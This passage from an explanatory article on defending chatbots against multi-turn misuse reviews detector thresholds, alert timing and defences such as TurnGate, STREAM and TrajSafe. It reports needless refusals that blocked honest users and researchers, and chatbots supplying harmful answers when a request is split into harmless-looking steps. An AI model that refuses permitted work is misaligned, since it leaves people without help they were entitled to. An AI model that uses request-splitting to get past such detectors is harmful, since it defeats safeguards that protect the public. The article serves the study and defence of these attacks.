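The evidence for the other case is much thinner. In an article about a Wall Street Journal investigation, Digital Trends writes that Claude's restrictions "reportedly interfered" with researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were trying to work with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. This was presumably the outbreak on a cruise ship in spring 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *'The CDC is not even a player.'* (2026) confirms that outbreak and the CDC's late involvement in it, but doesn't mention Claude. "Restrictions" could mean the model's own refusals, a filter or a limit on an account,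 so this case isn't evidence against any one of them.

Providers have to weigh such cases against the harm their chatbots might do. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, summarising the same investigation, reports that OpenAI executives told staff the models shouldn't refuse too often, so as not to block health researchers. It also reports that some users received dangerous instructions.

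### What lowers false alarms, and what it costs

One remedy is to train the detector on more hard negatives, so it learns that mentioning a profession or asking a second time doesn't make a conversation harmful. CarryOnBench's conversations could be used for this, because the honest users in them do most of what a detector checks for. But an operator would first have to remove the conversations in which the chatbot supplied disallowed content, or the detector would learn to ignore harmful outputs whenever the user seemed honest.

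Hard negatives take time to collect and label, and training on them can lower recall because some harmful conversations look like them. Suppose this training halves the hierarchical detector's false-positive rate to 1.4% but reduces recall to 88% (both figures are invented). In 100,000 conversations with a base rate of 1%, false alarms fall from 2,772 to 1,386 and precision rises from 25% to 39%, but the detector misses 120 harmful conversations instead of 79. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on what the 41 additional missed conversations contain.

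Another remedy is to score the request together with the tactic. Suppose a classifier estimates that a full answer to the pudding question has a 0.05 risk of breaking the policy, and the student's messages contain four suspicious cues. A detector that added 0.2 for each cue would give her 0.85, which is more than a blunt request with a risk of 0.80 and no cues would get. A detector that instead raised the request's own risk by 10% for each cue would score them

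pudding: 0.05 × 1.4 = 0.07

blunt request: 0.80 × 1.0 = 0.80

The multiplication works only if the request's risk is estimated correctly, and a model has already misjudged any request that was wrongly refused. If the classifier also reacts to the words "set alight" and rates the pudding 0.70, the student's score becomes 0.98. The operator should therefore use a different model from the one that refused, or have the classifier rate the likely answer instead of the wording. Either option adds computation. This kind of scoring can also miss people who split a harmful request into harmless-looking parts, because each part is low-risk on its own.

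Verified credentials provide evidence that a message can't. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reports that the scientist Kevin Esvelt, who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, wants the industry to withhold more biological information from everyone except approved users. Esvelt has tested chatbots under assumed identities, which verified accounts would make harder.

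Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people send the same request and the same claim to be a professional, and 900 of them are honest. A provider verifies 720 of the honest people and, by mistake, one of the dishonest ones. The detector can now give less weight to the claim in those 721 conversations. But of the 279 people left unverified, 99 (35%) are dishonest, compared with 10% of the original group. If the detector treats a missing credential as suspicious, this will count against the 180 honest people without one, who might be students, freelancers or staff of institutions the provider doesn't recognise.

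Verification also requires people to give the provider identity documents or employment details, and it confirms who they are, not what they intend to do. An account can also pass to someone else after verification. Checking takes time, so a security team or health agency would need to get approval before an emergency. Hugging Face similarly advises having a suitable model vetted and ready before an incident.

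Finally, an operator can check each flagged conversation a second time. If 1 in 1,000 conversations is harmful, the hierarchical detector flags 2,889 of 100,000 conversations, 92 of them correctly. If a second checker then confirms 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless ones, 83 correct flags and 140 false ones remain. Precision rises from 3% to 37%, while recall falls from 92% to 83%.

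The improvement depends on the second checker making different mistakes from the first. If it is also suspicious of users who explain themselves, it might confirm 40% of the harmless conversations, and precision would reach only 7%. A human reviewer may notice at once that the student is asking about a pudding, but reading 2,889 conversations at five minutes each would take about 240 hours, nearly all of it spent on the private conversations of people who had done nothing wrong.

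## When a detector should act, and what follows an alert

Checking a flagged conversation a second time reduces false alarms, but the chatbot may supply the disallowed content before the check is finished. An operator therefore also needs to know when alerts come. The alert time is the first turn at which the score of the conversation so far reaches the threshold:

alert time = min{t : pt ≥ τ}

If the score never reaches τ, there is no alert.

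### Earlier alerts and more false ones

Suppose a town buries a prize for a treasure hunt. The town's chatbot may answer questions about the parks but must not reveal the hiding place. A player asks which parks are on the hunt map, then which of those parks closed for an hour on Monday, then which flower bed in that park has new plants. The chatbot answers every time, and its third answer, at turn 6, reveals the hiding place. A parent planning a picnic and a gardener ask similar questions for unrelated reasons. A detector scores the three conversations after each turn (the scores are invented).

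| Visitor | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Parent | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Gardener | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The alert times depend on the threshold.

| Threshold | Alert for the player | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | Turn 6, when the answer is already out | None |
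| 0.70 | Turn 5, just before the answer | None |
| 0.40 | Turn 3 | Gardener at turn 3 |
| 0.25 | Turn 2 | Gardener and parent at turn 3 |

A test on finished conversations would miss most of this, because the final scores are 0.90, 0.30 and 0.35, and thresholds of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.40 all sort the three visitors correctly. But at 0.80 the live alert comes too late to protect the prize, and at 0.40 the detector interrupts the gardener at turn 3, although her score later falls. Hu and colleagues scored each of their test conversations once, near its end, so their 92.1% recall doesn't measure how many alerts would have come before the harmful output.

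*HRGuard* (2026) is a defence against relationship manipulation in conversations with AI agents. It has one threshold for a single turn and another for a running total that fades over time. With most of the models tested, it acted mainly at turn 2. However, the main experiments supplied labels identifying the attacker and the victim, which a detector on a live service would have to work out first.

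### Requests split into harmless-looking parts

A user can split a forbidden request into questions that look harmless but whose answers, combined, provide what the policy forbids. This differs from escalation because the user doesn't have to ask for more each time. Many people ask each of these questions for innocent reasons, so a detector has to judge what the answers provide together.

Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026), in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, measured how splitting a harmful goal into steps affects how often chatbots give harmful answers. Their benchmark, HarmAmp, has 432 harmful scenarios and 446 harmless ones that sound sensitive. Each comes with a plan of about four steps, which a simulated user follows while building on the chatbot's replies. GPT-5-mini never gave a harmful answer when the user put the whole harmful goal in one message, but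 it did in 14.4% of conversations when the user worked through the steps. For the older Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from 9.9% to 86.4%.

These figures don't represent all harmful requests. Guo and colleagues kept only goals that divide naturally into at least three stages, and rewrote 242 of the 432 harmful scenarios to fit their criteria. A longer conversation also contains more replies that could be harmful.

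*SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, concludes that a detector must link sessions to catch some split requests. It would need to do so if the player asked his three questions in separate threads.

### TurnGate checks the reply before delivery

*One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes TurnGate, a detector built for split requests. When the user sends a message, the chatbot writes a candidate reply, which the service holds back while TurnGate reads it, the new message and the conversation so far. TurnGate outputs a single token, 1 to pass the reply or 0 to block it. If it blocks the reply, the user receives a refusal, and in the experiments the conversation ends.

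TurnGate's task is to find the round at which the conversation first supplies enough to carry out a harmful goal. Shen and colleagues call this the closure turn:

t* = min{t : Suff(xt, g) = 1}

Here xt is everything TurnGate reads in round t, including the candidate reply, and g is the harmful goal. Suff equals 1 if that information would be enough for a capable person to achieve the goal. If Suff never equals 1, t* is infinite and TurnGate should let every reply through. Shen and colleagues use g only to label the data and don't give it to TurnGate.

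In the treasure hunt, closure comes in round 3 only because of how the chatbot answers. The player has what he needs if the candidate reply names the flower bed by the pond, but not if it explains that gardeners replant several beds every week. A detector that read only his messages could not distinguish the two cases.

*THRD* also assesses replies, but only after the user has received them, and it uses the result in the next round. *THRD* argues that one partly helpful reply rarely completes a violation. That may be true of most replies, but when a reply does complete one, a judgment in the next round is too late. TurnGate avoids this delay, but users wait longer to see the first word because the service can't show an answer while the chatbot is still writing it.

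### Branching conversations with harmless matches

To train TurnGate, Shen and colleagues needed conversations with a known closure turn. They started with 400 harmful goals in chemistry and cybersecurity and had a program play the user. The program could try several next messages from any point in a conversation, so the conversation branched. When a language model judged that a branch had supplied enough to achieve the goal, the search stopped and the researchers saved the path that led there.

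They then had the program pursue 400 harmless goals that share technical vocabulary with the harmful ones. With 20 conversations per goal, the data set has 8,000 harmful conversations and 8,000 harmless ones, which serve as hard negatives. In one harmless conversation, a user asks about the sociology of drug trafficking over three rounds. Three other detectors blocked it, each at a different round, while TurnGate let it finish.

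A second language model checked that the information was sufficient at closure and insufficient one round earlier. The paper describes no human check of these labels. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that closure depends on what the user already knows. If the player had walked past the closed park on Monday, he would need one fewer answer, and closure would come one round earlier than labeled.

TurnGate's training data contain little evidence about what happens after a refusal. When the chatbot refused, the program went back, tried another branch, and left the refused branch out of the saved path. TurnGate therefore learned mostly from conversations in which the chatbot kept answering.

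### How often TurnGate acts in time

Shen and colleagues reserved 15% of the goals for testing. The test set has about 1,200 harmful and 1,200 harmless conversations, but they cover only 60 goals of each kind. The table shows what share of conversations each detector blocked, and when.

| Detector | Harmful: at closure | Harmful: too early | Harmful: missed | Harmless: blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
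| Llama Guard 3 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3Guard | 12.0% | 9.2% | 78.8% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.2, with the chatbot's replies | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.2, user messages only | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-4B trained on whole-conversation labels | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% | 39.1% |
| TurnGate before reinforcement learning | 34.3% | 27.8% | 37.9% | 16.0% |
| TurnGate | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% | 16.6% |

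The model trained on whole-conversation labels blocks 91.1% of harmful conversations, the highest recall in the table, while TurnGate, which uses the same base model, blocks 82.3%. But the first model mostly blocks before closure, and it also blocks 39.1% of harmless conversations, more than twice as many as TurnGate. Labels that mark the closure turn therefore seem to help a lot.

The evidence that reading the candidate reply helps is weaker. GPT-5.2 missed far more harmful conversations when it was given the replies than when it had only the user's messages. The two versions also had different instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the replies. The main comparison doesn't include a version of TurnGate trained without the replies, which would have tested this directly.

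TurnGate first learned to predict the labels. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for passing replies before closure and blocking at closure, and penalised false alarms, misses and early blocks. This second stage raised the share blocked at closure by 7.1 percentage points and the share blocked too early by 13.1 points, so about two thirds of the additional blocks came too early. Shen and colleagues nevertheless credit it with more accurate timing.

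Some early blocks are worse than others, so Shen and colleagues also give partial credit. In the version they use for their main summary score, a block in round 2 of a conversation that closes in round 4 earns 2/4, or 0.5. A block at closure earns 1 and a miss earns 0. TurnGate's average was 0.602, which implies that its early blocks earned

(0.602 − 0.414) / 0.409 = 0.46

on average. A typical early block thus came a little less than halfway to closure.

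An early block does no harm if the user really is working toward a harmful request, but an honest gardener could have sent the same opening messages. The 16.6% false-positive rate was measured on hard negatives, which are harmless conversations that resemble harmful ones, so the rate for ordinary traffic is probably lower. However, if harmful conversations are rare, even a much lower rate could mean that most blocks affect honest users.

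TurnGate also does worse on unfamiliar subjects. When Shen and colleagues trained it only on chemistry and tested it on cybersecurity, it missed 50.3% of harmful conversations, compared with 20.8% after training on cybersecurity. When they trained it on cybersecurity and tested it on chemistry, misses rose from 11.8% to 41.2%. They call the decline moderate, but an operator would probably want training data on a new subject before using TurnGate to cover it.

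In a live test, a simulated user adapted to each refusal and kept trying. It reached its goal in 26% of cases with five tries and in just under 68% with 25. The other defences did worse, but this failure rate is still high. A service should therefore keep track of its blocks and respond to a series of them, for instance by adding each one to the record of withheld content described earlier.

### Adding a warning to the prompt

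A mistaken block stops an honest user completely, so researchers have also tested gentler responses. Kuo and colleagues trained a small model, STREAM, to detect malicious intent in conversations. If STREAM finds any, it adds a written warning to the user's latest message before the chatbot receives it. The chatbot then decides how to reply.

In tests with three automated methods of multi-turn attack, STREAM reduced the average success rate on GPT-4.1 from 83.3% to 40.7%. The same small model without training on labelled conversations reduced it only to 79.3%, so that training accounts for most of the effect. STREAM helped less on o4-mini, where the rate fell from 84.7% to 58.0%.

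The average for GPT-4.1 combines very different results. The success rate fell below 20% for two of the attack methods, but only from 100% to 90% for the third. An operator who expects STREAM to halve the number of successful attacks could see a much smaller reduction if its users mostly rely on the third method. Some of the attacks counted as failures may also have obtained disallowed content, because the cut-off for success described earlier was strict.

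The main results for STREAM don't include a false-positive rate for harmless conversations. They do include GPT-4.1's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which fell from 91.3% to 87.2% with STREAM. Unnecessary warnings may have caused some of this drop, since MMLU consists of ordinary exam questions.

### Steering the reply

TrajSafe, which Guo and colleagues tested on HarmAmp, gives the chatbot more specific guidance. It reads the conversation and the user's new message before the chatbot replies. Usually it does nothing, but when it does step in, it adds an instruction to the chatbot's context, ranging from mild caution to outright refusal. In the treasure hunt, TrajSafe might tell the chatbot to ask what the visitor is planning, describe the planting only in general terms, or offer the official hints instead.

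Guo and colleagues trained TrajSafe by letting a conversation continue from the same point under several different instructions and rewarding the better outcomes. The reward is

R = 0.5 (1 − h) + 0.5 s

where h is the harmfulness of the conversation, from 0 to 1, and s measures whether TrajSafe intervened the right number of times. In a harmless conversation, s is 1 if TrajSafe never intervened. A single intervention in four rounds reduces it to 0.3 × 3/4 = 0.225. In a harmful conversation, s is 0 with no interventions and 1 with one or two, and each further intervention costs 0.3. TrajSafe therefore learns to intervene seldom, even when the user's goal is harmful.

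The next table gives the results for 132 harmful and 146 harmless scenarios that Guo and colleagues kept out of training. The first two columns show how often the chatbot gave a harmful answer in the harmful scenarios, and the last two show how often it needlessly refused in the harmless ones.

| Chatbot | Harmful answers, alone | Harmful answers, with TrajSafe | Needless refusals, alone | Needless refusals, with TrajSafe |
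|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.4% | 9.9% | 8.9% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.4% | 0.8% | 21.2% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 14.4% | 0.8% | 12.3% | 15.1% |

For GPT-5-mini, these percentages mean that harmful conversations fell from 19 to 1, while needless refusals rose from 18 to 22. That is a good tradeoff for most operators. GPT-oss-safeguard, a larger model that screened each user message with the full history, left 8 harmful conversations and led to needless refusals in more than half of the harmless scenarios. TrajSafe was also faster, adding 34% to the time per round with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 90% for GPT-oss-safeguard.

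In harmless conversations, TrajSafe intervened in about 5% of rounds. If a conversation lasts about four rounds, as the plans in HarmAmp do, these interventions would affect at most one honest user in five, and many of those users might only have to answer a question.

The results come from simulated users, and a classifier rather than people labeled answers as harmful or not. The training and test scenarios also came from the same process. When Guo and colleagues built scenarios from an unrelated benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B with TrajSafe still gave harmful answers in 15.4% of them, down from 73.1% without it.

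STREAM and TrajSafe can't be ranked from these figures, because the researchers used different chatbots, simulated users and definitions of harm. The evidence for TrajSafe is stronger, mainly because Guo and colleagues also tested it on harmless conversations. Neither method uses the candidate reply, so both must predict what the chatbot will reveal.

An operator can set a lower threshold for asking a question than for blocking, because a mistaken question inconveniences an honest user much less than a conversation ended by mistake. In the treasure hunt, the chatbot could ask about the visitor's plans at 0.40 and withhold its answer at 0.70. It would then ask the gardener one odd question at turn 3 and stop the player at turn 5.

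### Ending the conversation

In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations in its consumer chat apps. Claude decides whether to end a conversation, and may do so only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or if the user asks it to. Anthropic tells Claude not to do this when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The company introduced the feature mainly as a precaution in case models have welfare, but mentions safeguards as a further benefit.

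This rule is unusual because it responds directly to repeated attempts to get around refusals. Anthropic expects it to apply only in extreme cases. When a reporter tried to trigger it for The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, Claude kept chatting. One failed attempt doesn't show how often the feature works, but it fits Anthropic's description of a last resort.

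Ending a conversation is a mild penalty. The user can immediately start a new thread, or edit an earlier message and continue from there, and the rest of the account is unaffected. This protects people Claude has misjudged, but it also resets any detector that tracks only one thread.

### Human review and account bans

Stronger measures apply to the account. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag conversations or accounts, and trained staff review them in context, including patterns of behaviour over time. The reviewers can dismiss a flag, pass it on for closer investigation or ban the user. A ban may extend to the user's other accounts, and OpenAI tries to stop banned users from opening new ones. The company notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

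Trying to get around safeguards can break OpenAI's rules even if the chatbot refuses every time. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says that the company may issue warnings or limit access, and that it considers repeat violations when choosing a penalty. Users can appeal, so an honest user who rephrases a wrongly refused question can contest a penalty, but only after it has affected her.

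Human review is usually too slow to stop a particular reply. If a detector alerts at turn 5 and a reviewer opens the case two hours later, the chatbot has already answered. Review is better suited to decisions about accounts, where mistakes harm the user more and reviewers have more time to avoid them.

Banning an account works only if the person can't return with another one. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports on an account that, according to a lawsuit, OpenAI's systems flagged for gun violence in June 2025. OpenAI deactivated it, but the user opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. The user is the alleged perpetrator of the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and OpenAI says it learned of the second account only after the shooting.

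The lawsuits also allege that OpenAI's safety staff recommended telling the police and that its global affairs team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denies that Lehane was involved in the original decision or that public relations influenced it.

Review can also reverse an alert. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) quotes a complaint alleging that OpenAI's automated system deactivated a man's account in August 2025, and that an employee restored it the next day after deciding the deactivation was a mistake. The plaintiff alleges that the man used ChatGPT to harass her. If the allegations are true, the employee reversed a correct alert.

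### Flags in the Raine complaint

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. In their complaint, quoted in *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025), they allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. They also allege that the number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, and that ChatGPT continued to engage with him throughout.

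If the numbers are right, even a 90% threshold would have produced 23 alerts, so the threshold would have mattered less than whether an alert led to any action. The weekly count is also a signal, because it rose at least sixfold over a few months.

Self-harm alerts call for a different response from attempts to misuse the chatbot, because banning a user at risk of self-harm could cut him off without making him safer. OpenAI says ChatGPT now directs people in distress to crisis services and encourages them to contact someone they trust. In rare cases, if a teenager's account is linked to a parent's and reviewers find possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may also notify the parent. It introduced parental controls in autumn 2025, after the Raine family sued.
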